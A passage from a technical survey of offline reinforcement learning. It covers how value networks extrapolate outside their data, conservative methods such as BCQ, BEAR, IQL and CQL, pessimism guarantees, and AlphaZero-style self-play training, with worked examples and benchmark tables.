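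The "tandem" set-up of Ostrovski and colleagues, which pairs two agents, helps to separate the effect of the missing feedback from other causes. Both agents used a form of Double Q-learning, but in about 12 of the 57 games the passive agent strongly overestimated some values, and the errors grew during training. The passive agent failed in many more games than that, so strong overestimation cannot explain every failure.

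When the active agent took more random actions, the passive agent's score came closer to its partner's. Having the game sometimes repeat the previous action at random made no substantial difference, presumably because it did not widen the range of actions in the data. Extra training on the same data made the passive agent worse. When 10% to 20% of its training data came from its own play, the gap between the two agents shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared. In Chen and colleagues' model-based version, the agent collected new data when its model's errors suggested unfamiliar states. It recovered the active agent's performance with new interactions amounting to 6% of the offline dataset.

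### What bootstrapping adds

Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the failure but does not cause it. Their strongest evidence is that the copied agent collapsed even when it learned from actual returns. Its estimates were accurate for actions common in the data but poor for other actions, and overestimating a few of those was enough to ruin its play.

Bootstrapping can also do serious harm where data is plentiful. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained offline agents on long simulated robot tasks with up to a billion recorded steps, about a thousand times the usual amount. They removed goals that might require generalising beyond the data, and checked that data collected the same way was enough to solve smaller versions of the tasks. None of four standard methods solved all four tasks. Using a network with 591 million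 weights improved performance on some tasks, but not enough to master them.

Park and colleagues then isolated the cause in a "combination lock", a line of states with two actions each. The right action moves the agent one state forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The data covered every state and action evenly. They compared a learner whose targets bootstrap after one step with one whose targets bootstrap after 64. Both learners fitted their targets about equally well, but the one-step learner's values were much further from the truth, and its errors grew with distance from the end. A small training error is therefore weak evidence that a bootstrapped value is accurate.

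Xu and colleagues repeated the test with locks of 512 to 4,096 states. On clean data, the one-step learner's error grew about a thousandfold. If its one-step errors had stayed the same size and been independent, making the lock eight times as long should have increased the total error less than threefold. The one-step errors must therefore have grown or tended to have the same sign.

Bootstrapping after 64 steps avoided this growth, but only when the recorded actions were good. When Xu and colleagues mixed wrong actions into the log, the 64-step learner's accuracy fell sharply because its targets included the effects of those mistakes.

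## What a network outputs where it has no data

The estimate of 15 for the unseen courier call in the delivery robot examples was an assumption. A trained network's output for an unseen input depends on the network's structure and training. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that such outputs are often neither unpredictable nor overconfident, contrary to common belief.

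Whether outputs far from the training data are "arbitrary" and whether they are "confident" are separate questions that need separate tests. If the outputs were arbitrary, two networks trained in the same way should disagree there. Only some outputs can express confidence. A win probability of 99% leaves little doubt about the result, but a Q-value of 15 doesn't indicate how certain the estimate is.

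### Outputs that keep growing

Many value networks consist of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Along any straight line away from the data, every unit's output eventually stays positive or stays at zero. Beyond that point, the network's output is a linear function of distance.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted small networks to y = x² using inputs between −3 and 3. The curve's slope is about 6 at x = 3, so beyond that point a ReLU network roughly follows the line 6x − 9. At x = 6 this gives 27, but the true value is 36. Linear extrapolation can therefore underestimate as well as overestimate. Because it continues the trends at the edge of the data, a learner that takes the largest estimate will select the upward ones. When the true function is made of straight lines,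 like y = |x|, a ReLU network can extrapolate almost perfectly.

Training on familiar inputs can also have a large effect on distant ones, which makes self-excitation possible. The kernel K(x, x′), which measures this effect, can grow with distance. In the simplest linear model, f(x) = wx, K(1, 1) is 1 and K(1, 10) is 10, so an update that raises the output at 1 by 0.1 raises the output at 10 by 1. In a two-layer ReLU network, Yue and colleagues found that a change in the output at (0.1, 0.2) came with a change about 4.5 times as large at (4, 4).

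Layer normalisation weakens them. It subtracts the average from a layer's signals and divides by their spread, so making all the signals ten times larger doesn't change the result. In the same test, the kernel of a network with layer normalisation was highest at the reference point and faded with distance. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved a related result for infinitely wide networks, an idealisation that often predicts how real networks behave. They showed that a single normalised layer keeps the average output over random starting weights within a finite bound for any training set, whereas without layer normalisation some training sets make that average grow without limit far from the data.

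The bound depends on the training process. Ziomek and colleagues also show that a network with layer normalisation can have other weights that fit the data equally well but give unbounded outputs. A bounded output can also be inaccurate. In their tests on simple curves, ordinary networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while normalised ones quickly levelled off, even when the true function was a straight line.

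A network's output can level off outside the data and still be higher for unseen actions than for recorded ones. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) examines which actions learned Q-functions rate highest in simulated robot tasks. The table gives the average action size as a fraction of the largest possible size.

| Task | Recorded actions | Highest-valued, no layer normalisation | Highest-valued, with layer normalisation |
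|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Pen (a robot hand) | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| AntMaze, small maze | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| AntMaze, largest maze | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

An action reaches the maximum size only if every motor command is at its limit. A linear function of the commands is always highest at a corner of their allowed range, so linear extrapolation would produce this pattern. Repeated maximisation during training cannot explain it, because these Q-functions learned only from recorded pairs of states and actions. The table alone does not prove overestimation, since full power is sometimes the best choice. But as *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* points out, nothing in the data prevents the values from being too high outside the range of recorded actions.

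Sometimes the estimates barely vary across actions. *Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares two datasets for a small task with known Q-values. In one, the actions varied by up to 0.5 around the best action, and the learned Q-function was accurate. In the other, they varied by only 0.05, and the learned values were nearly the same for every action in a state. The second dataset contained only good actions, so it included no evidence that other actions were worse.

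### Outputs that settle on a constant

Kang and colleagues found, by contrast, that when networks take images or text as input, their outputs often move towards a constant as the inputs become less like the training data. This constant is the output that would minimise the average training loss if the network gave the same output for every input.

This guess depends on the loss:

- With squared error, it is the average of the training targets.
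- With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it is the frequency of each class in the training data.
- With a loss that trains the network to predict both a mean and a spread, it is the overall mean and the overall spread of the targets.

The experiments tested all three losses on eight datasets. The unfamiliar inputs included blurred faces, sketches of objects that the networks had seen only in photographs, and product reviews by new customers. The researchers measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a separate, simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the classifier could do this, the closer the networks' outputs generally came to the best constant guess. The predicted spread increased with unfamiliarity, so the outputs were not all shrinking towards zero.

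Kang and colleagues argue that training shapes each layer's weights to respond to a limited set of patterns, which an unfamiliar input matches less well. The input's signal therefore weakens from layer to layer, leaving the output to be determined by the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When they set the signal in a late layer to zero, the remaining output was close to the best constant guess. They observed the weakening signal in networks with and without normalisation.

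Drift towards a constant can make decisions more cautious. In one experiment, an agent earned 1 for naming the object in a picture correctly, lost 4 for naming it incorrectly, and got 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, naming any particular class earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so an agent that predicted these average rewards for every picture would decline. A network trained to predict rewards did decline more often as the pictures became noisier. An ordinary classifier, whose training labels never included "decline", almost never did.

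Where it has no data, a value network trained with squared error would output values close to the average of its training targets. If the data came from an expert, that average is high, so a disastrous unfamiliar action could receive a fairly high estimate. Rocha and colleagues consider a plausible constant output more dangerous in some respects than a runaway one, because it arouses less suspicion.

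The drift also has exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered pictures of digits to mislead a classifier, its outputs moved away from the best constant guess, and the altered pictures produced stronger signals inside the network than the originals did. In a network that estimated people's ages from photographs, blur produced the expected drift, but scattered bright and dark pixels raised the estimated age. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles. Both kinds of input were unfamiliar but contained patterns that the network had learned to respond to.

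### When each pattern appears

Rocha and colleagues explain the two patterns mainly by the type of network. A classifier outputs probabilities, which cannot grow without limit, and normalisation also restrains growth. Rocha and colleagues expect runaway outputs from networks without normalisation that predict an unrestricted number from a few inputs. Many Q-networks for robot control fit this description.

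The direction of the shift also matters. Suppose a model's output is b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights starting at zero. In the training data, x₁ varies evenly between −1 and 1, x₂ is always 0, and the target is 5 + 2x₁. Training finds b = 5 and w₁ = 2 but leaves w₂ at zero, because x₂ is 0 in every example.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Output | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 25 | Continues the trend in the data |
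| (0, 10) | 5 | Equals the average target |
| (1, 10) | 7 | Equals the highest output in the data |

The first two inputs are equally far from the centre of the data. The first, like an extreme motor command, makes a familiar signal much stronger. The second, like blur and many other image changes, replaces that signal with something the model does not respond to. The third input contains a familiar signal at full strength and an unfamiliar part that the model ignores, so the output looks normal.

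Similar results can arise in much larger models. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) studies pretrained networks that classify the rows of a data table. It proves that such a network gives all sufficiently distant rows the same prediction if its attention mechanism stops distinguishing between the training examples at that distance.

### Familiar parts in a new arrangement

Each point on a Go board is empty, black or white, so a position cannot contain extreme values the way a motor command can. An unusual position consists of ordinary stones, mostly in ordinary local shapes, and only their overall arrangement is new. The number of changed stones is also a poor measure of distance from the training data, because a single stone can close a ring. Wang and colleagues compared a cyclic position with a non-cyclic one that differed by one stone.

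KataGo typically estimated a winning chance above 99% in these positions, which does not fit a drift towards a constant. The best constant guess for the player to move should be near 50%, because every self-play game has one winner and one loser. The attacker had also learned to find positions that KataGo handled badly, so the deliberately altered digits are a closer comparison than the blurred photographs.

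Networks that process images or boards often apply the same weights to every small patch, so they can handle new arrangements by reusing what they learned about the parts. *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (2026) describes this reuse in image restoration with a formula that rebuilds an image from small patches of the training images. When the image noise was strong, the formula closely predicted what a network trained on faces would output for other kinds of images. But restoring a patch depends mostly on nearby pixels, while the safety of a Go group can depend on a connection across the board.

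Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested a chess network on arrangements of pieces absent from its training data. They trained it to choose the move that Stockfish, a leading chess engine, rates highest. They started with about 528 million training positions and removed every one that had an extra piece of some type, such as a third white queen, or two bishops of one side on the same colour of square.

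| Test positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | One of Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Up to 15 knights and several rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The network nearly always followed the rules for moving pieces, even in the strangest positions, but its choice of moves worsened much more. Some of this drop may come from positions with many good moves, where matching Stockfish is harder. On puzzles, which mostly have a single good move, the network chose Stockfish's first move in 67.7% of positions with the excluded features and 70.5% of ordinary ones. The effect of a new arrangement can therefore be small or large. These results are about move choice, so they are only indirect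 evidence about value estimates.

*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence. Its program searches Go problems until it proves whether a group can live, so the network's estimates can be checked against the true answers. The network's values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. It learned from 2.5 million self-play games based on 2,946 problems from a book.

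Two of the test problems involved a rare technique called *ishinoshita*, in which a player lets the opponent capture stones and then plays on the emptied points to capture stones in return. In one position that Black wins, the network gave White a value of 0.99. In another problem, which White wins, it gave Black 0.99, which the search eventually corrected to −0.95. Shih and colleagues suggest that the technique was too rare in the training games, but they do not report how often it occurred.

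### How a win probability gets close to certainty

A bounded output can still hide an internal score that is far too high. A network typically computes an unrestricted score z and converts it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A sigmoid converts a score of 0 to a win probability of 50%, 5 to 99.3% and 10 to 99.995%. Raising the score from 10 to 100 would hardly change the probability. Because the output is bounded, it can't grow into the millions as some Q-values do, but it can still be wrong when it is near 0% or 100%.

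Extreme scores can result from training that works as intended. Suppose 199 of every 200 self-play games with a certain pattern on the board end in a win. The correct estimate of the win probability is then 99.5%, or a score of about 5.3. If a new position contains two such patterns and the network adds their scores, the odds of winning become 199 × 199 to 1, or nearly 40,000 to 1. The training games may never have contained both patterns at once, or may have lacked the one arrangement in which both are misleading.

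The 99.5% is based on how often positions with the pattern led to wins, not on how many of those positions resembled the current one. Calling the network "confident" can blur this difference, because a high win probability is a forecast about the game and doesn't measure how well the data supports that forecast.

### Errors that separate networks share

The small model also shows which errors should differ between networks. Suppose w₂ starts at 0.5 in one training run and at −0.5 in another. Both runs fit the data perfectly, but at (0, 10) the outputs are 10 and 0. This error is arbitrary because it depends on a starting weight that training never corrected. At (10, 0), both outputs are 25. If the true function levels off at 7, both networks are too high by 18, and more training runs on the same data would produce the same error.

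Larger networks show both kinds of error. The paired agents' networks agreed less about actions the active agent did not prefer. But Rocha and colleagues found that groups of separately trained networks gave confident wrong answers when extrapolating a wave pattern far beyond the data. Wang and colleagues found that the cyclic weakness also affects Go engines trained separately from KataGo.

Disagreement between networks can reveal some extrapolation errors, and averaging their outputs can reduce them. Neither method helps when all the networks make the same extrapolation error because they learned from similar data.

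## Staying near the data and lowering unsupported values

An offline learner cannot test a high estimate by acting on it, so its designers must decide in advance how to treat estimates that no data supports. Some methods stop the learner from using actions that the dataset lacks, while others allow such actions but lower their estimated values.

### Batch-constrained Q-learning

Fujimoto and colleagues designed BCQ (batch-constrained Q-learning) in response to the failures they had measured in Hopper. Its tabular form makes one change to Q-learning. After a recorded step from s to s′ with reward r, the learner updates:

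Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) · Q(s, a) + η · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here η is the step size, and the maximum runs only over the actions a′ that appear with s′ in the batch.

For the delivery robot whose log has no courier calls, the depot's value is now 11.06, the value of driving, instead of 15, the estimate for calling the courier. The estimate for driving from the garage drops from 10.25 to its correct value of 7.06, so the robot hands the parcel to its colleague at the garage for a return of 9.

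In a deterministic environment, the rule is guaranteed to converge to the best policy that uses only recorded actions, provided that every recorded next state either ends the episode or has a recorded action of its own. From any recorded state, this policy does at least as well as the one that collected the data. It can do better by joining parts of different episodes, which researchers call stitching. For example, if one episode reaches the yard quickly but then goes wrong, and another gets there slowly but then delivers the parcel, the learned policy can combine the quick start with the successful finish.

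A robot with continuous actions almost never repeats an action exactly, so the deep version of BCQ looks for actions similar to those in the batch. It chooses an action in three steps:

1. A generative model proposes ten actions. It has learned to reproduce the recorded actions for a given state, so its proposals resemble what the data-collecting policy did in similar states.
2. A perturbation network shifts each proposal towards a higher Q-value, by at most a small amount Φ.
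3. A Q-network scores the adjusted actions, and the agent takes the one with the highest score.

The number of proposals and the size of Φ determine how far the agent can depart from the data. The agent imitates the data when there is one proposal and no shift, and the method becomes ordinary Q-learning when proposals are unlimited and Φ spans the whole range of actions.

For training, BCQ generates candidates in the same way at the recorded next state and scores them with two Q-networks:

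target = r + γ · maxᵢ [0.75 · min(Q₁, Q₂) + 0.25 · max(Q₁, Q₂)]

The index i runs over the candidates, and both networks learn from the same target. Suppose the networks assign one candidate values of 9 and 10, and another 6 and 14. A simple average favours the second candidate, by 10 to 9.5. The weighted minimum favours the first, by 9.25 to 8, because the networks' estimates for it are closer together.

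Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ on three simulated robots against DDPG, DQN and behavioural cloning, which copies recorded actions regardless of reward. DQN is a deep version of Q-learning for discrete actions, so they divided each motor command into ten levels. They reused the final-buffer, concurrent and imitation experiments and added a fourth dataset of imperfect demonstrations, with 100,000 steps from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and with added noise otherwise.

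BCQ matched or beat the policy that collected the data in every task. It also beat all the other methods except on pure expert data, where cloning did best. On the imperfect demonstrations, DDPG, DQN and cloning did poorly, while BCQ clearly outperformed the noisy expert. Its value estimates stayed stable throughout, unlike those of DDPG and DQN.

Further tests linked these gains to the constraint. When Fujimoto and colleagues increased Φ on expert data, performance dropped and the values became less stable. They also tried training a policy to choose the actions on which a group of four or ten Q-networks disagreed least. This kept the values stable, but the policy still strayed from the expert's actions and did worse than BCQ. With slightly different settings, BCQ's values also sometimes became unstable late in training, possibly because the generative model had begun to propose unfamiliar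 actions.

### Support matching and implicit Q-learning

An action can be rare in a dataset and still have plenty of examples. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) argue in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* that BCQ follows the data's action frequencies too closely. If the data comes from random behaviour, a policy that resembles it also acts nearly at random, even when the data is enough to tell which actions work. If BCQ samples ten candidate actions, an action that makes up 1% of the data is among them only about 10% of the time.

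Their method, BEAR, restricts which actions the policy may use but not how often it uses them. Let β(a|s) be the behaviour policy, meaning the policy that collected the data. The allowed policies satisfy:

π(a|s) = 0 wherever β(a|s) < ε

Within this limit, the policy can take the best action every time. Because β is usually unknown, BEAR approximates the limit by comparing samples:

maximise the average of minⱼ Qⱼ(s, a) over π, subject to MMD(recorded actions, actions from π) ≤ 0.05

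The index j runs over several Q-networks. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much two sets of samples differ. In simulations, Kumar and colleagues found that with few samples, MMD mainly reflects whether the policy's actions lie in the same region as the recorded actions, and is less sensitive to how often each action occurs.

They also prove a bound on how much value a constrained learner can lose:

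average loss ≤ γ/(1 − γ)² · [C · δ + (1 − γ)/γ · g]

δ is the error in fitting the training targets, averaged over the data, and g is the value lost by excluding the best actions. C measures how much more often the allowed policies could visit a state than it appears in the data. It equals 1 if the only allowed policy is the one that collected the data, and it can be infinite if allowed policies can reach states absent from the data. A looser constraint lowers g but raises C. At γ = 0.99 the factor in front is 9,900, so the bound is more useful for showing this trade-off than for predicting losses.

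When trained on a million steps from a partly trained policy, BEAR consistently beat BCQ, which often scored about the same as behaviour cloning. BCQ did well on near-optimal data and poorly on random data. An unconstrained learner showed the opposite pattern, since random behaviour leaves few actions untried. BEAR was the only method that learned from both kinds of data.

Even a constrained policy can produce actions slightly outside the data, and the Q-network must then extrapolate. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid this by never evaluating an unrecorded action during training. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) trains a network for V alongside the one for Q, using two losses:

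loss for V = w · u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

loss for Q = [r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)]²

The weight w is τ when the recorded action is worth more than V(s), and 1 − τ when it is worth less. At τ = 0.5, V(s) is the average value of the recorded actions. A larger τ gives underestimates more weight than overestimates, which moves V(s) towards the value of the best recorded action. Statisticians call the result an expectile.

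Suppose 90% of the recorded actions in a state are worth 10 and the rest are worth 20:

| τ | V(s) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.0 |
| 0.7 | 12.1 |
| 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 0.99 | 19.2 |

Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as τ approaches 1, V(s) approaches the best value achievable with recorded actions, which BCQ's restricted maximum is also meant to estimate. Values of τ very close to 1 make training harder. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes τ = 0.7 as a balance between exploiting the best recorded actions and limiting the effect of noise in a finite sample.

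IQL uses a separate network for V so that lucky outcomes don't inflate its value estimates. If the asymmetric weights applied directly to the targets r + γV(s′), a lucky crossing of a slippery bridge would make driving across it look better than it is. Instead, the loss for Q first averages over such outcomes, and the asymmetric weights then act only on differences between actions.

IQL trains a policy to copy the recorded actions, giving each a weight that grows exponentially with Q(s, a) − V(s). It doesn't use this policy to train the values. In a small maze with one good recorded run and 99 random ones, the values of the data-collecting policy fell too quickly with distance from the goal, while IQL's values stayed close to the optimal ones.

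### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers doubtful values instead of restricting the policy directly. It comes from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a group that overlaps heavily with the one behind BEAR. The basic loss, averaged over the data, is:

loss = α · [Σₐ π(a|s) · Q(s, a) − Σₐ β(a|s) · Q(s, a)] + ½ · [Q(s, a) − target]²

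The squared term is the usual fit to a bootstrapped target. The sum with π pushes down the values of actions the current policy is likely to choose, and the sum with β pushes up the values of recorded actions in proportion to how often they occur. The coefficient α sets the strength of both pushes, which cancel for an action the policy and the data use equally often. If the value of a rarely recorded action is overestimated, the policy chooses it more often, and the downward push on it becomes stronger.

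In a table, the loss is smallest when:

learned value = target − α · [π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1]

Suppose a state has three actions, each of which ends the episode, and α = 1. Action C is rare in the data, and a few lucky examples have raised its target to 14, although its true value is 8. The current policy therefore chooses C 80% of the time.

| Action | Share of data | Policy's probability | True value | Target | Learned value |
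|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 10.83 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 9.67 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 | 14 | 7 |

The targets give this policy a value of 13.1, but its true value is 8.3. The learned values give 7.65, which is below the true value, and A now ranks first. The learned values of A and B are slightly too high, so the bound holds for the policy's average but not for every action. Without the upward push, every learned value would be 1 lower. All three would then be below the true values, but the policy's estimated value would fall to 6.65.

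If the policy now switched abruptly to A, C would no longer be pushed down, and its value would climb again. The version of CQL that Kumar and colleagues use most replaces the sum involving π with log Σₐ exp Q(s, a), so the downward push is always strongest on the highest estimates. With this version, the values in the example settle at 10.35, 9.47 and 10.50 when α = 1, and C still ranks first. When α = 2, they settle at 10.39, 9.58 and 9.93, and A ranks first.

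The lower-bound theorem extends the calculation to long episodes. For every state s in the dataset:

V̂(s) ≤ V(s) − α · (total of D) + (total sampling error)

D(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) · [π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1]

V̂ is the learned value of policy π. Both totals are discounted sums over the states that π visits from s onward. D measures how far the policy departs from the data. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, and in the example it is 5.45. The theorem therefore guarantees that V̂(s) is no higher than V(s) once α times the total of D outweighs the sampling error. It has several conditions:

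- The downward push must use the same policy that the learner is evaluating. When the policy keeps changing, a related theorem requires it to change slowly.
- The value of α must be large enough for the amount of data. With no sampling error, any positive α is enough. With sampling error, the bound holds only with high probability.
- Every action must have a positive share of the data in each recorded state. Strictly, the theorem therefore covers rare actions but not absent ones.
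- The values must be in a table. Kumar and colleagues extend the result to linear models and to some idealised neural networks, but not to deep networks in general.

"Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" compares neural networks' predicted values with actual returns on three Hopper datasets. The predictions of conservative Q-learning (CQL) were too low by 43, 11 and 7, while BEAR's were too high by 66, 1,399 and 4. Taking the minimum of 20 separate Q-networks overestimated the return by between about 2,500 and 885,000, so disagreement between networks was not enough to prevent overestimation.

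The main benchmark was D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. On its scale, a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. The table compares CQL with cloning, BEAR and BRAC-v, which penalises distance from the behaviour policy. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze.

| Dataset | Cloning | BEAR | BRAC-v | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, partly trained policy | 6.6 | 33.2 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
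| Walker2d, random and expert mixed | 0.7 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 91.1 |
| Hopper, random and expert mixed | 10.1 | 10.1 | 11.1 | 110.5 |
| AntMaze, medium maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.2 |
| AntMaze, large maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 |

CQL's largest gains were on data mixed from several policies and on mazes that required stitching together parts of different trajectories. It had little or no advantage when a single policy had collected the data. On Atari games with only 1% of the usual data, it scored 14,012 in Q\*bert, where the next-best method scored 384. With 10% of the data, its lead was smaller, and another method outscored it in two of the five games. IQL later roughly matched CQL on nine robot locomotion datasets, with a total score of 692 to CQL's 698. On six AntMaze datasets, IQL scored 378 to CQL's 304, and it trained about four times as fast.

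### Pessimism and the data it needs

Lowering value estimates where the data gives little support is called pessimism. To see why it can work, suppose the learner can estimate the value of any policy π to within some margin b(π), and subtracts this margin from the estimate. The result is a lower bound on the policy's true value and is at most 2b(π) below it. The learner then picks the policy with the highest lower bound.

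1. The chosen policy's true value is at least its lower bound.
2. That lower bound is at least as high as the lower bound of any other policy π.
3. The lower bound of π is at least V(π) − 2b(π).

Together, these steps give:

V(chosen) ≥ V(π) − 2b(π)

This holds for every π, so the learner does nearly as well as any policy whose margin is small. The margin depends on how much data there is for the states and actions that π visits. In a table, each state-action pair typically contributes an amount proportional to 1/√N(s, a), where N(s, a) is the number of examples, and pairs with no examples contribute the maximum amount. The data therefore needs to cover only one good policy well, a condition known as single-policy coverage, and the learner doesn't have to know in advance which one.

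Without pessimism, the chosen policy's margin also matters, and choosing the highest raw estimate favours policies with large positive errors. Ruling this out would require data that covers every policy the learner might choose. The constant C in the BEAR bound expresses this kind of requirement because it covers all allowed policies.

Suppose the delivery robot estimates the value of driving at 12.68, give or take 2, and that of the untried courier at 15, give or take 20. The lower bounds are 10.68 and −5, so the robot drives and earns 11.06 on average. It would still drive if the courier's true value were 18. The guarantee compares the robot's policy only with policies that the data covers, and the margin of error for the courier is too wide to give a useful bound.

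CQL has a similar guarantee relative to the policy that collected the data. With high probability, the learned policy is worse than that policy by at most an amount that depends on sampling error and on how far the learned policy departs from the data. It is better if there is enough data and α is chosen suitably. These conditions are easier to satisfy than single-policy coverage of an excellent policy, but a policy that improves on poor behaviour may still be poor.

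### Too much caution

CQL's penalty depends on an action's share of the data, whereas statistical uncertainty depends on the number of examples. If a policy always takes an action that makes up 10% of the data in a state, D is 1/0.1 − 1 = 9, whether the data contains ten examples of that action or 100,000. A smaller α is enough when there is more data, but a single α may still penalize some actions too much and others too little.

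Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested this weakness on Walker2d and HalfCheetah. They mixed random and expert behaviour in datasets of a million steps each, raising the random share from 50% to 90%. CQL's scores fell as the random share grew, even though the 90% dataset still contained 100,000 expert steps. Some of the fall may come from training on good examples less often rather than from the penalty. To address both problems, their method samples rare kinds of data more often and lets the policy depart further from the data before the full penalty applies.

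By 2025, newer methods had overtaken CQL and IQL on D4RL. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* reports these average scores across 28 datasets:

| Method | AntMaze | Adroit (robot hand) | Locomotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 40.8 | 54.0 | 60.8 |
| IQL | 50.7 | 69.3 | 59.9 |
| ReBRAC | 60.6 | 75.0 | 71.0 |
| PARS | 81.6 | 79.9 | 77.3 |

PARS is the paper's own method and could be tuned over about ten settings, while most of the rival scores come from earlier papers. Small differences therefore mean little, but the gap in AntMaze is much too large to dismiss for these reasons.

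PARS still builds on TD3+BC, which penalises the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. It also scales up the rewards, uses layer normalisation, and trains the Q-network to give very low values to impossible actions, such as motor commands hundreds of times beyond their limits. These changes make the value estimates slope downward outside the data without directly penalising actions that the robot might need.

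The paper criticises IQL for a different kind of caution. If the recorded actions form two separate clusters and the best action lies between them, a policy that only copies recorded actions cannot find it. A policy that can move a short distance from the data may find it, but only if the Q-network's estimates between the clusters are accurate.

Conservative offline training can also slow later online learning. After offline training and 300,000 steps of online training, CQL averaged 68.7 in AntMaze. A method that started online learning from scratch, with the offline data mixed in, reached 78.4, and PARS reached 95.2. But conservative training does not always prevent improvement. In tests by Kostrikov and colleagues, IQL's total over six AntMaze datasets rose from 370 to 474 with a million steps of online training.

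### Unseen states and opponents

All these methods mainly control how a learner treats unseen actions in recorded states. BCQ restricts the maximum at recorded next states, IQL fits V to the values of recorded actions, and CQL lowers values only at recorded states.

When the trained policy reaches a state absent from the dataset, the ten actions that BCQ's generative model proposes are themselves extrapolations. CQL's loss never directly lowered the network's values in such states. Its pessimism may generalize to those that resemble the training data, but the lower-bound theorem applies only to states in the dataset.

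An agent acting alone can often tolerate this gap. If it takes familiar actions in familiar states, it mostly reaches familiar states. Chance may take it elsewhere, but only about as often as it did when the data was collected. Suppose a gust of wind leads to an unfamiliar state 1% of the time, and the agent's estimate there is wrong by 50. This adds only 0.5 to its average error, and gusts do not become more frequent if the agent handles them badly.

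An opponent can make a rare event happen every time, because its replies determine whether the next position is in the data. Suppose the replies in the data for each position account for 99% of past opponents' choices. Against another opponent of the same kind, the engine has about a 61% chance of staying within the data for 50 replies. An opponent trying to leave the data can do so with its first reply. If it also finds the reply that the engine misjudges by 50, the average error rises from 0.5 to 50.

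Pessimism about the engine's own moves does not solve this problem. In the small game, every recorded White gave the losing reply when Black played left. Thousands of such games would leave almost no sampling uncertainty, so Black's lower bound on the value of left would be close to a 9-point win, even though a new White could reply differently and win.

For the bound to hold against every opponent, the learner would have to treat each reply missing from the data as a possible loss. A Go position can have more than 200 legal replies, and few of them appear in any dataset, so the learner would rate nearly every move as a loss.

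## Whether game engines trained on final results share the problem

A Go engine produces new games throughout its training and fits its value estimates mainly to their results, so most causes of the offline failure are weak or absent during training. Once training stops, its estimates for unfamiliar positions can still be wrong, and losing a game no longer corrects them.

### The AlphaZero loop

KataGo follows the basic design of AlphaZero, a program that the company DeepMind trained from scratch at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a network that takes a position s and returns move probabilities p and a value v. The value estimates the result for the player to move, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Training starts from random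 weights and repeats five steps:

1. The program plays both sides of a game. Before each move, it runs a search of 800 visits guided by the network.
2. The search returns a probability for each move, written π, based on that move's share of the visits. The program picks its move from π.
3. When the game ends, the rules give the result z.
4. The program stores every position from the game with its π and with z, seen from the side of the player to move.
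5. Training adjusts the weights on batches of 4,096 stored positions, and the updated network plays the next games.

The loss for one position is:

loss = (z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) · log p(a) + c · ‖θ‖²

The squared term fits the value v to the final result, a target that contains no other value estimate. The sum over moves pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the last term keeps the weights θ small. If the program won six and lost four of ten games from positions that the network cannot tell apart, the squared term is smallest at v = 0.2, the average result. AlphaZero trained for 700,000 batches in each game, using 44 million games of chess and 21 million of Go.

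The search decides which positions to evaluate. At each position in its tree, it follows the move with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(s, a) + C · p(a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

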